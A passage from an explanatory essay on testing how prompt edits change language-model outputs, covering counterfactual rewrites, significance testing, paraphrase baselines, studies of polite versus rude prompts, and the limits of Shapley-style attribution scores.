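Masking "Netanyahu" reduced OLMo's right-leaning articles for this headline from seven in ten to one in ten. If the synonym had no such effect, the better explanation would be that the model responded to the politician, whatever the headline called him. Using another politician's name would raise the same problem as swapping place names. *Explaining the Deep Natural Language Processing by Mining Textual Interpretable Features* (2021) points out that a substitute introduces a new concept, which can itself change the prediction.

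Researchers disagree about how much it matters in practice whether words are deleted or replaced. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, tested explanations by keeping the highest-scoring fifth of the words and either deleting the rest or replacing them with words from unrelated texts. In their example, a model gives the review "a gorgeous witty seductive movie" a positive score of 0.78, against 0.50 for an empty text. When the other words are deleted, "gorgeous" and "seductive" score 0.72, which preserves 79% of the difference. When the other words are replaced, the score is 0.61, which preserves 39%.

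Basu and Chakraborty also measured how often the chosen words did better than an equal number of random words. When Llama 3.2 judged whether one sentence follows from another, one set of explanations won 86.4% of these comparisons under deletion but only 42.6% with filler, which is worse than random. Such large gaps were uncommon. Changing the edit moved the result across the researchers' threshold for positive evidence in 5 of 28 cases, and the median gap for short texts was 1.7 points. With long film reviews, filler usually gave the higher figure, probably because deleting four fifths of a review leaves very little normal text.

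*SyntaxShap* (2024) reports little difference for Mistral 7B between replacing words with random ones and blocking the model's attention to them, and the explanation methods ranked the same under both. In *Double Trouble* (2021), deleting one word from each film review lowered a classifier's accuracy by 3.5 points, and replacing it with a word proposed by another model lowered it by 2.2. Deleting about half the words, as LIME does, lowered it by 16.4. This suggests that unnatural text is less of a concern when a user removes a word or two than when a program removes many at once. OLMo's headlines may be an exception, since they are so short that one mask hides a tenth of the prompt.

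Having a language model rewrite the text avoids gaps and underscores, but the rewrite may change more than the user asked for. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *RATE* with reward models, which grade answers when developers train a language model. They added typos to film reviews that began with a vowel, then asked GPT-4o to make the reviews begin with a consonant and change nothing else. GPT-4o also corrected the typos. One review's grade rose from −7.6 to −5.6, which would suggest to anyone who overlooked the corrections that the reward model gave lower grades for opening vowels.

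Their remedy is to rewrite twice. GPT-4o turned the new version back into one that began with a vowel, and this second rewrite also scored −5.6. Neither rewrite had typos, so comparing the two correctly showed that the first letter had no effect. The method requires the rewriting model to make the same unwanted changes in both directions, at least on average. It would not help if, for example, a model added detail when making a text more positive and cut detail when making it more negative, because the two rewrites would then also differ in detail. A chatbot user could apply the same idea by comparing the answers to two rewritten prompts, rather than the answers to the original prompt and one rewrite.

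### Changing a concept and keeping the rest

Some questions concern a concept expressed in several parts of the prompt. For instance, an applicant's first name, pronouns and membership in a women's sports team may all indicate gender. Testing whether gender affected a model's assessment requires changing all of these while keeping the applicant's qualifications the same.

Comparing the model's assessments of many real applications from women and men does not isolate the effect of gender, because the applications also differ in other ways that the model may be responding to. Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals*, illustrate this problem with a patient who writes to an online clinic about a cough, a sore throat and a loss of taste. In the example, one disease causes both the cough and the loss of taste, so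 patients who report one often report the other. If a model gives these patients a particular diagnosis, comparing them with other patients does not show which symptom the model relied on. Loss of taste is a confounder here, so an edit that tests the effect of the cough has to leave the loss of taste unchanged.

The sore throat is different because coughing can cause it, which makes it a mediator, a step through which the cough has some of its effect. An edit that removes the cough but keeps the sore throat measures the direct effect of mentioning a cough, while one that also lets the sore throat disappear measures the total effect.

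The same choice arises with gender. *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) presents a set of artificial job applications in which gender influences education and work experience, which in turn influence how qualified the applicant is. Changing only the gender tests whether a model treats two people with the same career differently. Letting the career change as a result tests how the model would treat someone whose gender had also shaped their career. Both are counterfactuals about gender, and they can give opposite answers. An applicant who suspects the model of discrimination will usually want the first test.

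Gat and colleagues compare two ways of obtaining the changed text. In generation, a language model rewrites the original, following instructions on which concept to change and which to keep. In matching, a program searches existing texts for one that has the desired value of the concept and is otherwise similar to the original. For the restaurant review "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter", generation might produce a version with a friendly waiter. Matching might find another customer's review that praises the pizza, the atmosphere and the service. Matching can be up to 1,000 times faster, but it needs a large collection of labeled texts, which an ordinary user does not have.

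Both methods were tested on restaurant reviews that people had edited by hand to change the opinion of the food, service, ambiance or noise. Each method's error was the distance between its estimated effect on five sentiment models and the effect of the human edit. ChatGPT had an average error of 0.32 without examples and 0.30 with three. A small model trained on human edits did best, at 0.28. The best matching method had an error of 0.52, and picking a random review with the desired value had an error of 0.66. Averaging over ten edits or matches reduced the error of every method, so it helps to use several rewrites rather than one.

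Generation also did better than matching in a second test, which used posts that GPT-4 had edited to change the writer's age, gender or job. ChatGPT's error was 0.39, compared with 0.59 for the best matching method. But GPT-4 had also written the reference texts, so the test may have favored edits by a similar model.

Toker and colleagues later obtained the opposite ranking. They started from equations for how concepts such as gender, education and experience influence each other, and had GPT-4o write each text from the resulting values. To make each counterfactual, they changed one value, updated everything that depended on it, and had GPT-4o write the text again with the same outline and background details. Measured against these references, generation had an error of 0.55 and the best matching method 0.34. They argue that language models had done well on the restaurant test mainly because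 they edit the way people do.

That criticism is fair, but the new test has its own bias toward matching, because the candidate texts came from the same equations as the references. The rewriting model also had to predict how a change of gender would alter the rest of a career. Someone who wants to keep the career fixed doesn't need that prediction, so the poor result for generation is less relevant to their question. The restaurant test, in which an editor changes only one thing, seems closer to what most users would do with their own prompts.

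Toker and colleagues also used their texts to measure how strongly models respond to a person's race, gender and age. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, which were not trained on the data, generally responded less than models that were, and the researchers suspect that the models' developers deliberately reduced such responses. However, when predicting whether a nurse would face violence at work, GPT-4o responded to race more than any of the other four models. The figures for job applications also include changes in education and experience, so they do not isolate the response to gender.

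### Choosing edits interactively

An automatic search looks for any edit that crosses the threshold, but a user often wants to check a particular suspicion. *Understanding Large Language Model Behaviors through Interactive Counterfactual Generation and Analysis* (Cheng, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) presents LLM Analyzer, a tool for this purpose. The user enters a prompt and a test for the output, such as whether the answer contains a certain word. The tool divides the prompt into segments that it can remove without breaking the grammar. In "intense pain in the neck", for example, it keeps "in the neck" together because removing only "neck" would leave an unfinished phrase. An automatic grammar checker found no new errors in 97.2% of the shortened sentences.

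Users can merge segments, enter their own replacements or choose ones that a language model suggests. The tool runs each version five times and lists the results in a table. Colors show each segment's Shapley-based score. Users can group the versions by the segments they contain or open any version to read its text.

Cheng and colleagues illustrate this with an exam question about a woman who is 22 weeks pregnant and has a urinary tract infection. GPT-3.5 correctly chose the antibiotic nitrofurantoin. Most versions of the question that kept both the stage of pregnancy and the burning sensation also produced the right answer, but in 20 versions the model chose it less than half the time. The researchers then changed 22 weeks to 38, when doctors should not prescribe the drug. GPT-3.5 recommended it less often but did not always stop. This showed that the model did not use the stage of pregnancy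 reliably enough to be safe, while removing that detail would have shown only that the model used it.

Eight people tried the tool on a question that required combining several facts. All had used language models, and seven already knew methods for explaining them. They had 20 minutes to work out why the model gave its answer, what would change the answer and what would leave it the same. All finished. On a five-point scale, they rated the tool 4.62 for trying out changes and 4.38 for finding a change that led to a different answer. They rated it lower for explaining why the model gave its answer (3.75) and for finding what would keep the answer the same (3.62). Two participants had trouble interpreting the Shapley scores.

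All participants looked at the colored scores first, but nearly everyone then filtered the table for versions of the prompt that gave a different answer and sorted them by length to find the smallest edit. One participant found that removing two apparently irrelevant segments made the model answer wrongly. Participants kept returning to the full text of the edited prompts because the table alone did not make clear what had changed. This suggests that scores and edits work well together, since the scores narrow the search and the edits give users something concrete to check. However, the study had no comparison group, and the ratings measure experienced users' opinions of the tool, not whether their conclusions about the model were correct.

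Participants rated their confidence in using the system at only 3.50, and Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that its flexibility adds mental work. Users also have to define in advance what counts as a changed answer, which is easy when the answer is a drug name but much harder when it is a story.

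## Telling the effect of an edit from chance

Someone testing an edit in a chat window will usually ask once with the original prompt and once with the edited one. Suppose the question calls for a yes or a no, and the model answers "yes" with probability *p*. If the edit does nothing, the two answers still differ whenever one happens to be "yes" and the other "no", which has probability

$$p(1-p)+(1-p)p=2p(1-p)$$

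When the chance of "yes" is 80% (*p* = 0.8), an edit that has no effect on that chance would still appear to change the answer 32% of the time. A drastic edit that cut the chance to 20% would appear to change it 68% of the time. A changed answer is thus only about twice as likely after the drastic edit as after the useless one, and about a third of such drastic edits would go unnoticed.

Running each version of the prompt more times helps separate the effect of an edit from chance, though more slowly than most people expect. The table assumes that 80% of the answers to the original prompt are "yes". The middle column gives the 95% Wilson interval for the true rate of "yes" answers. Such intervals contain the true rate about 95% of the time.

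| Runs of each version | 95% interval for the true rate | Chance that a useless edit produces a gap of 20 points or more |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 49% to 94% | 39% |
| 30 | 63% to 90% | 7% |
| 100 | 71% to 87% | under 0.1% |

Thirty runs were more than enough for the Gemma case, where the rate fell from 87% to 3%. Smaller effects take more runs to detect. A user would need about 290 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of telling a rate of 80% from one of 70%.

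### Comparing whole sets of answers

Counting works when the user knows which feature to count. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, offer a test for free text that does not require choosing a feature in advance. They call it distribution-based perturbation analysis. It needs only repeated answers and an embedding model, which represents the meaning of a text as numbers. With ten runs of each version, it works like this:

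1. Run the original prompt ten times and the edited prompt ten times.
2. Score the similarity of every pair of answers to the original prompt. These 45 scores show how much the answers vary when nothing changes.
3. Score the similarity of each original answer to each answer from the edited prompt, which gives 100 scores.
4. Measure the distance between the two collections of scores. This distance is the effect size. Rauba and colleagues use the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and has a fixed maximum.
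5. Mix the 20 answers together, divide them at random into two groups of ten, and calculate the distance again. Repeat this many times.
6. Find how often a random division gives a distance at least as large as the real one.

The last step gives the p-value. If *B* is the number of random divisions and *c* of them match or exceed the real distance, then

$$\hat p=\frac{1+c}{1+B}$$

This shuffling is called a permutation test. If the edit does nothing, it does not matter which answers are labeled "edited", so the real division should look like any random one. The test shuffles whole answers rather than similarity scores because each answer contributes to many scores, so the scores are not independent of each other. Shuffling takes almost no compute because it reuses answers the model has already written.

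The same test works on yes-or-no answers. Suppose the model answers "yes" 8 times out of 10 before an edit and 3 times out of 10 after it. About 7% of random divisions are at least this uneven, so the difference would not meet the customary 5% threshold. With 30 answers before and after, the same drop in the rate of "yes", from 24 to 9, would easily meet it.

Testing many edits raises the number of false alarms. If a user tests 17 words that have no effect, each at the 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 58%. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. Rauba and colleagues recommend it as a default. For 17 words, each p-value would have to be below about 0.3%. The user then needs more runs to keep the same chance of detecting a real effect.

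Rauba and colleagues interpret a result above the threshold as no detectable shift in meaning under the chosen similarity score, which does not establish that the edit had no effect. There may have been too few runs to detect an effect, or the answers may have changed in a way that barely affects the score. A different dose in an otherwise identical paragraph of medical advice could easily be such a change.

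### What the test found

In the first of three case studies, Rauba and colleagues asked nine models a medical question, then added an instruction to act in a certain role. They expected the answers to change little for four medical roles, such as doctor and nurse, and clearly for a comedian, a robot from the future, a conference reviewer and a child. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 mostly fitted this pattern. None of the eight tests of medical roles on these two models showed a significant effect, while five of the eight tests of the other roles did. Among the seven smaller models, 7 of 28 tests were significant for medical roles and 6 of 28 for the others.

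The researchers conclude that smaller models are less robust, which may be true, but one of the seven, Llama 3.1 8B, behaved as they expected a good model to. They also ran 72 tests at the ordinary thresholds, which would produce three or four false alarms even if no role mattered. The effect sizes are distances, and a distance calculated from a few answers is rarely zero. For GPT-4, distances from 0.15 to 0.27 were not significant, so a value of 0.2 is weak evidence of an effect by itself.

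In the second case study, which is closer to what a patient might want to know, the models gave advice on preventing heart disease, based on British guidelines and a short description of the patient. The advice should have changed after some edits, such as a change in cholesterol that moved the patient into another risk group, but not after others, such as a change of name. Phi-3 best met this standard when the researchers allowed a false alarm rate of 1%, and Mistral 7B did when they allowed 5%.

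The third study kept the prompt fixed and replaced the model. Only SmolLM and Llama 3.1 differed significantly from GPT-4. The lack of a significant difference for the other models is weak evidence that they answer like GPT-4, since the researchers say the result depends on the number of runs.

Rauba and colleagues also varied the length of the prompt from 100 to 900 tokens, and none of the eight roles had a significant effect at 800 tokens or more. A short instruction may matter less in a long prompt, such as one that includes a long document, or its effect may just be harder to detect.

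The choice of measure can reverse a finding. None of the medical roles had a significant effect with OpenAI's ada-002 embeddings, but all eight roles did with each of three other embedding models. The researchers also tried six ways of measuring the distance between the collections of scores. Every role was significant with three of them, but only two or three roles were with the others. The comedian and the child usually produced the largest effects whatever the measure, as the researchers emphasize, but a user who wants a yes-or-no verdict on "Act as a doctor" would get opposite answers depending on the measure.

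It is also unclear which similarity score best matches a reader's judgment. In *Estimating LLM Consistency*, Wu, Lin and colleagues (2025) had 2,976 people rate the similarity of pairs of answers to the same prompt, and compared their ratings with four automatic scores. On questions about a short story, the correlations between scores and ratings were 0.82 to 0.91 for two of the three models tested. On prompts taken from real chats, they were only 0.51 to 0.70 for all three models. That is another reason to check a specific feature where possible, such as whether the answer recommends a statin.

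### Seventeen words and six toxic texts

In their study of prompt-counterfactual explanations, Goethals and colleagues ran an experiment on toxic text that shows how hard it is to test many words when the behavior is rare. They ran 1,000 prompts 100 times each through LLaMA and OLMo, and kept those that most often led at least one of the models to write text a classifier judged toxic. Then they searched for words that lowered the number of toxic outputs when masked.

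One 17-word prompt, about the website Breitbart's call to fly the Confederate flag, led OLMo to write toxic text in 6 of 100 runs. A word counted as an explanation if masking it brought that number below 5. The published list gives the five most effective words. Masking "call" or "Confederate" brought it to 0, and masking "Breitbart", "flag" or "high" brought it to 1.

Some words would pass this test even if none of them mattered. The calculation below is the present author's, not Goethals and colleagues'. If OLMo's true rate were 6% whichever word the mask covered, the chance of fewer than 5 toxic texts in 100 runs would be

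$$\sum_{k=0}^{4}\binom{100}{k}\,0.06^{k}\,0.94^{100-k}\approx 0.28$$

Four or five of the 17 words would then pass by luck. (The published results for other prompts also include words with a count of exactly 5. If 5 is low enough, the chance rises to 44%, and seven or eight words would pass.)

Luck of this kind does not explain counts as low as 0 and 1, however. They would be common only if the true rate were lower than the original count suggests:

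| True rate if no word matters | Chance that a word passes | Words expected to pass, out of 17 | Words expected to have a count of 0 or 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 28% | 4.7 | 0.3 |
| 2% | 95% | 16.1 | 6.9 |

If the true rate were 2%, chance would produce counts much like the published ones, including the zeros for two words. The original prompt's 6 toxic texts would then be the unusual result. A prompt with a 2% rate reaches 6 or more in only 1.5% of attempts, but the researchers started with 1,000 prompts and kept those with high counts. If 100 of the 1,000 prompts had a true rate of 2%, one or two would have reached 6 or more by luck. Results selected for being extreme tend to be less extreme when measured again, an effect called regression to the mean.

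So the five words may matter, or the original prompt's count may have been high by chance. A few hundred fresh runs of that prompt would settle which. The underscore may also have lowered the counts, as it may have with the headlines. The difference is also not significant in the permutation test, where comparing 6 toxic texts with none gives a p-value of about 0.03, ten times the corrected threshold for 17 words.

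Other prompts in the same experiment give much stronger evidence. The prompt "A Florida teacher was suspended last month for forcing a" led OLMo to write toxic text in 24 of 100 runs. Masking "for" reduced this to 0, masking "forcing" to 1 and masking the final "a" to 4. Chance cannot plausibly explain a fall from 24 to 0. The search could have reported two more single words but found none, so masking any of the remaining seven left the count at 5 or higher. This is evidence that the underscore alone did not cause the drops.

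Goethals and colleagues then checked whether the words they had found would help testers provoke toxic text. New prompts built around five words from the explanations produced it 3.0% of the time, compared with 2.3% for prompts built around five random words from the most toxic prompts. They see this as a sign that the explanations are useful. But with 100 prompts in each group and the variation they report, the standard error of the difference is about two percentage points, so the 0.7-point gap could easily be due to chance.

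### Harmless rewording as a baseline

An edit can change the output far more than chance would, yet no more than a paraphrase that keeps the prompt's meaning. In that case, the user has learned that the answer is sensitive to wording, but not that the edited detail is especially important.

*Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) measured this sensitivity in 13 models, using two sets of factual questions and two of mathematics problems. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the paraphrases. The researchers discarded those that were nearly identical to the original and used two automatic checks to remove those that changed the meaning. People who reviewed about 1,250 pairs agreed with the checks 92% to 98% of the time. The models always picked the most likely next token.

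For each question, Faghih and colleagues graded the answer to the original wording and compared that grade with the most common grade across the paraphrases. The two grades differed for up to 23% of questions. The rates were highest for very small models, Qwen3 0.6B on one set of mathematics problems and Qwen3 1.7B on one set of factual questions. For GPT-4.1, the grades differed on 3% to 5% of mathematics problems and 9% to 14% of factual questions. Larger models and models that reasoned at length before answering were generally more consistent, so today's leading models may be more consistent than any in the study.

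Most of this variation doesn't show up in average accuracy. Qwen3 1.7B got 16.9% of one set of factual questions right in the original wording, and the same share when the researchers took the most common grade across wordings. The grade changed for 23% of the questions, but gains on some canceled losses on others. Users would notice more changes than these figures count, since two different wrong answers receive the same grade.

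These results show a weakness in only repeating a prompt, because a model that gives the same answer ten times out of ten may give a different one when the user rephrases the question. Faghih and colleagues also calculate the chance that two randomly chosen wordings of a question receive different grades. With only two possible grades, this chance is 2*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is now the share of wordings that get one of the grades. When a user asks once with each wording, the result therefore depends on chance in both the sampling and the choice of words.

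The effect of an edit should therefore be compared with the effects of several paraphrases that keep the facts the same. Suppose removing an applicant's age from a prompt lowers the rate of favorable answers from 80% to 50%. If ten paraphrases give rates between 75% and 85%, age is a good explanation. If they give rates between 45% and 90%, age is not a good explanation, no matter how many runs each rate is based on. When an edit is tested alongside 19 paraphrases and is no more disruptive than they are, it has a one-in-20 chance of causing the largest change.

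A better design, though it takes more model runs, is to make the same edit in every paraphrase and average the differences. This also guards against edits whose effect reverses with the surrounding words, as happened when Mohammadi added "only" before a flight's price.

### Polite and rude prompts

Research on whether rudeness improves answers shows what can go wrong without such a baseline. In *Mind Your Tone*, Dobariya and Kumar (2025) asked GPT-4o 50 multiple-choice questions in five tones, ten times each. Accuracy rose steadily from 80.8% for very polite prompts to 84.8% for very rude ones, which began with phrases such as "You poor creature, do you even know how to solve this?" The difference was highly significant, and being rude to chatbots became popular advice. In November 2026, Quiroz-Gutierrez was still reporting the result in *Fortune*, in *Being mean to ChatGPT can boost its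 accuracy*, along with the researchers' warning about the effects of uncivil language.

A difference of four percentage points on 50 questions is two questions. The significance test compared ten runs of the same questions with the same few phrases, so it ruled out sampling noise but could not show that the result would hold for other questions or other rude phrases. *Mind Your Tone* (Dobariya and Kumar, 2026) repeated the test on the same 50 questions, and the trend disappeared. GPT-4o scored 82.2% with very polite prompts, 80.4% with neutral ones and 82.6% with very rude ones. Another model tested, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, gave effectively identical answers in every run, so repeating the questions added no information. For that model, the paper therefore compared tones question by question on a larger set of 570 questions.

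Cai, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Tone Change the Answer?*, had already made that kind of comparison on 1,446 questions in six subjects. They averaged the runs for each question and based their intervals on the variation between questions. Across three models, tone made a significant difference only in some humanities subjects, where rudeness lowered accuracy for two of the models. Most of these effects disappeared when they pooled the subjects.

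The choice of phrases may matter as much as the tone. In the 2026 repeat, threats lowered GPT-5-nano's accuracy on the 570 questions from 82.4% to 71.2%. *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Dobariya, 2026) used a differently worded threat and asked for step-by-step reasoning. In that study, GPT-5-nano scored 86.9% with the threat and 86.4% with a neutral opening. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the neutral tone went from the least accurate of seven to the most accurate between the two studies. Because the phrases and the instructions both changed, comparing the studies cannot show which caused the differences.

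Kumar and Dobariya's main finding is that tone changed the length of answers by up to 44.3%, far more than it changed accuracy. But their rude opening included the words "Do not waste my time or give any extra text", and their neutral one asked for a single letter. Both are instructions about length, so a polite request for a short answer might have had the same effect.

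## What prompt tests can and cannot establish in principle

If a user runs the original and edited versions of a prompt often enough to rule out chance, and the edit still changes the answer, the test proves that the output depends on the edited part, at least while the rest of the prompt stays the same. It doesn't show how the model gets from the prompt to the output.

### The same answers from different mechanisms

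A program answers 408 when someone asks for 17 × 24, and 425 when they change 24 to 25. It may have multiplied the numbers or looked up both answers in a stored table. Either way, the counterfactual explanation is that the answer would have been 425 if the second number had been 25. Attribution scores would not distinguish the two programs either, because software computes them from the answers. Some scores are designed to work this way. *Achieving descriptive accuracy in explanations via argumentation* describes a principle called implementation invariance, which requires identical scores for any two networks that always give the same outputs.

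More testing does not always reveal which mechanism produced an output. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) built two small networks, one with units that feed signals back to each other and one that passes the signal along a chain. After a fixed delay, both give the same outputs with the same probabilities, so no number of trials that set the input and read that output can tell them apart. Recording a single internal unit distinguishes them at odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials. The researchers also trained 30 networks to track whether a sequence contained an odd or even number of ones. All 30 were 100% accurate, but the smallest group of internal units that carried the answer had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

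Someone who only needed answers could ignore the difference between the table and the multiplying program if the two agreed on every possible question, but nobody tests every question. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines behavioral interpretability as the study of a model through a finite set of inputs and outputs. A table that is right about everything in that set may have no entry for the next pair of numbers. The mechanism therefore matters to a hospital that has checked a model's advice for a hundred patients and wants to use it for thousands more, and to an auditor who suspects that good behavior in tests hides something else. It matters much less to a programmer deciding whether to rename two parameters, or to a job applicant who wants to know whether their nationality changed the result.

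Prompt tests can still rule out some mechanisms. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) argues that behavior can inform and constrain theories about what happens inside a model. When Karvonen and colleagues moved *Phineas and Ferb* to the end of the list, Qwen mostly stopped choosing it. This rules out a mechanism that picks the most popular show regardless of position. But a mechanism that favors the first item and one that accepts the first suitable show it reaches could both produce this result, so the test does not distinguish between them.

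An edit that doesn't change the output proves less than one that does, because another part of the prompt, like the second date in the contract, may lead the model to the same output.

A true explanation of a model can also mislead people about the world. Wachter and colleagues note that a counterfactual describes a system's beliefs, which may be false. Even an accurate system can depend on something unrelated to what it predicts. Suppose a lender's model subtracts local prices from income to estimate what an applicant can afford. Changing the applicant's region may then change the decision, even if people in both regions repay equally often. Statisticians call an input like local prices a suppressor, which has no statistical link to the outcome but makes another input more informative. *Explainable AI needs formalization* lists Shapley values, LIME and counterfactual explanations among the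 methods that assign importance to suppressors. This correctly reflects what the model uses, but it does not show that people from the applicant's region are less likely to repay.

### Prompts that nobody would write

A test shows how a model responds to the prompts in the test, and many methods use prompts that nobody would write. *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (Feng, Wallace and colleagues, 2018) showed that models of the time could behave oddly on such text. The researchers repeatedly deleted the least important word from a question for as long as the model's answer stayed the same. One model read a paragraph about Nikola Tesla and answered the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" It gave the same correct answer when only the word "did" remained, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. When people answered questions shortened in this way,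 their score fell from 81 to 32 out of 100.

Another question asked where the Broncos practiced for the Super Bowl. The paragraph named two teams, yet "Broncos" was the first word the procedure deleted. Feng and colleagues attribute this to the model rather than to the measure of importance, because the model was not using the team's name. That seems right, and a user would want to know that the name was not being used. Scores for the later fragments are harder to interpret. In one question, "advertisement" went from the most important word to the least important after the procedure deleted one other word.

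Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, give a reason to distrust such results. Suppose developers train a model to judge the sentiment of single words, then explain its judgments by replacing each word with a mask. The mask never appeared in training, so the model's response to it depends largely on accidents, such as the random numbers that training started from. The change in the output is real, but it does not show how the model learned to treat the word, which is what people expect an explanation to show.

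Both papers studied small models trained for one task. Today's chatbots were trained on far more varied text, probably including fill-in-the-blank exercises, so an underscore should disrupt their output less. But OLMo's response to masked headlines suggests that the problem remains. It is also hard to judge by eye which prompts will be unusual for a model. *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs* (2025) reports that language models can understand strings that look like noise to people. *perturber* (2026) catalogs edits that look like no change to people, such as swapping a letter for a lookalike, but give the model tokens unlike those in its training data.

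One of several proposed remedies is for developers to retrain the model so that broken text is no longer unfamiliar. Feng and colleagues trained their models to be uncertain about shortened questions, with almost no loss of accuracy. The average length of the shortest question that kept the reading model's answer then rose from 2.3 words to 5.0, which is still very short. Hase and colleagues added copies of the training texts with most of the words hidden to the training data. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average across six datasets, but raised accuracy on texts with hidden words by up to 22.9 points. However, users cannot retrain a commercial model, and an explanation of the retrained model may not be true of the one they have been using.

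An easier option is to remove words in the least disruptive way. Hase and colleagues compared five methods, and the best were replacing the words with the model's own mask token and blocking its attention to them. Replacing words with zeros inside the model was up to 10 points less accurate. Another option is to correct the output afterward. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) discusses calibration, which rescales a model's probabilities without changing the model, but many chat services do not return those probabilities.

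Outsiders can fill the gaps left by removed words with fluent text. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh, 2024) used this approach to test attribution scores for models that write text word by word. *LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) added it to LIME. A program chooses which words to keep, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 fills in the rest. It writes 20 versions of each text, half intended to keep a classifier's label and half to reverse it. The researchers checked whether the scores ranked words that people had marked as important above the others. A random ranking would get 0.5. LIME-LLM got 0.681 for sentences from film reviews, 34% better than LIME, and 0.598 for ungrammatical sentences, 135% better.

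The second gain is less impressive than it sounds, since 0.598 is not far above chance. More importantly, agreement with people's choices measures an explanation's plausibility, not its faithfulness. The filler, like any substitute, also adds content of its own. A method that let a model paraphrase freely, and so change several things at once, scored only 0.439 on the film reviews.

### Why a score may not predict the effect of a change

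Medical researchers calculated Shapley values for the eligibility rules of a cancer drug trial. They took values close to zero to mean that a rule had no effect on the trial's survival result. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues use this case in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) to introduce a proof that such conclusions are unsafe in general.

The proof covers scores, such as Shapley values, that have two properties. First, the scores add up to the difference between the output being explained and the average output over a set of comparison cases. Second, if a model's output is the sum of separate effects of its inputs, each input's score depends only on that input's effect.

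A lender's system that considers only income shows where the trouble comes from. With one input there is one score, and it has to equal the whole difference:

$$\phi=f(x)-\mathbb{E}[f(X)]$$

Here *f(x)* is the applicant's chance of approval and the last term is the average chance over the comparison cases. If these are 60% and 40%, income scores 0.2. This score doesn't tell the applicant whether a slightly higher income would help. Two systems can produce the same two percentages even if the chance of approval rises with income near the applicant's current level in one and falls in the other, perhaps because higher earners tend to request larger loans.

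Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this can happen in any sufficiently flexible class of models, for any two behaviors a user might want to tell apart. Suppose the user adopts some rule for deciding from the score whether the chance rises or falls. Let *a* be the rule's probability of being right about a rising model, and *b* its probability of being right about a falling one, each taken for the model where the rule does worst. Then

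$$a+b\le 1$$

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so no rule that relies on the score can guarantee better results than a coin.

The theorem assumes that the input can take many values close to the applicant's and that some comparison cases lie further away. It also assumes that the model could combine any behavior near the applicant with a wide range of behavior elsewhere. The second assumption holds for neural networks of reasonable size but not for linear models, whose Shapley values correctly show the effect of a change.

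The theorem concerns the worst case, so it shows that a user cannot rely on a score without knowing more about the model, not that every score is wrong. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also tested ordinary networks, ten for each of eight standard datasets. They checked whether the scores showed which direction of change would raise the output and which inputs the output was sensitive to. Shapley values did about as well as guessing in almost every test. LIME, which the theorem does not cover, did much better on some tabular datasets but no better than guessing on images.

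None of the eight datasets contained text. The theorem also does not strictly apply to deleting a sentence, because the sentence has only two values, present or absent. It fits better when a part has many possible values, such as a price or an income. But the contract example leads to the same practical conclusion, since the same Shapley value was compatible with very different effects of deletion. There is also some evidence from inside language models. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) ranked a model's internal features with SHAP, the standard software for Shapley values, and the rankings disagreed with the measured effects of changing those features.

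*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of inputs that tend to occur together can be faithful, stable and complete. In a simulation with two equally influential inputs, their order flipped about half the time. When two inputs tend to occur together, a user should not infer much from which one is listed first.

### Running the change instead

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then running the model to answer it. Suppose the question is whether moving one input by up to 5% can change the output by more than 1%. Their test tries *n* random values in that range and reports an effect if any of them produces a change that large. It never raises a false alarm, and it finds a real effect with a probability of at least

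$$1-\left(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^{n}$$

where *ε* is the change that matters (0.01), *δ* is the range (0.05) and *L* is the fastest rate at which the output can change. If *L* is 1, five runs find the effect 92% of the time. Allowing ten inputs to move together raises the requirement to about 20,000 runs for a 90% chance.

Nobody knows *L* for a commercial chatbot, so its users cannot calculate how many values to try. But a user who wants to know the effect of one particular edit needs neither the formula nor a score. For example, a user can find out whether leaving out their age would have changed the answer by running the prompt with and without it enough times to rule out chance.

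This answer covers only one change to one prompt. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) shows how little it may reveal about the system as a whole. The paper calls an explanation informative if it reduces the complexity of the set of functions that the system could be computing. A single counterfactual is not informative in this sense if the system could be computing any smooth function, and Shapley values are not informative if it could be computing any decision tree. Explanations become informative when the developer guarantees that the output changes only gradually with the input, or that the explanation also holds for similar inputs.

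The proofs concern tables of numbers, but the same caution applies to prompts. Finding that age mattered in one application does not show that it matters in the next, which is another reason to repeat an edit in several paraphrases. An applicant who only wants to know about their own application needs less than Günther and colleagues' definition requires.

### When several explanations are true

A refused applicant would often have been approved if any one of several things had been different. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Bob's system refuses Alice a loan. Bob tells her that she would have received it if she had earned €10,000 more and worked two more years, but not that she would also have received it if she had been a man. She gets a raise, waits two years and receives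 the loan.

An invented scoring rule shows how both statements can be true. Suppose the system gives one point for every €1,000 of income, two for every year worked and 14 for being male, and approves anyone who scores at least 60. Alice earns €40,000 and has worked for three years.

| Application | Income | Years worked | Gender | Total | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's own | 40 | 6 | 0 | 46 | Refused |
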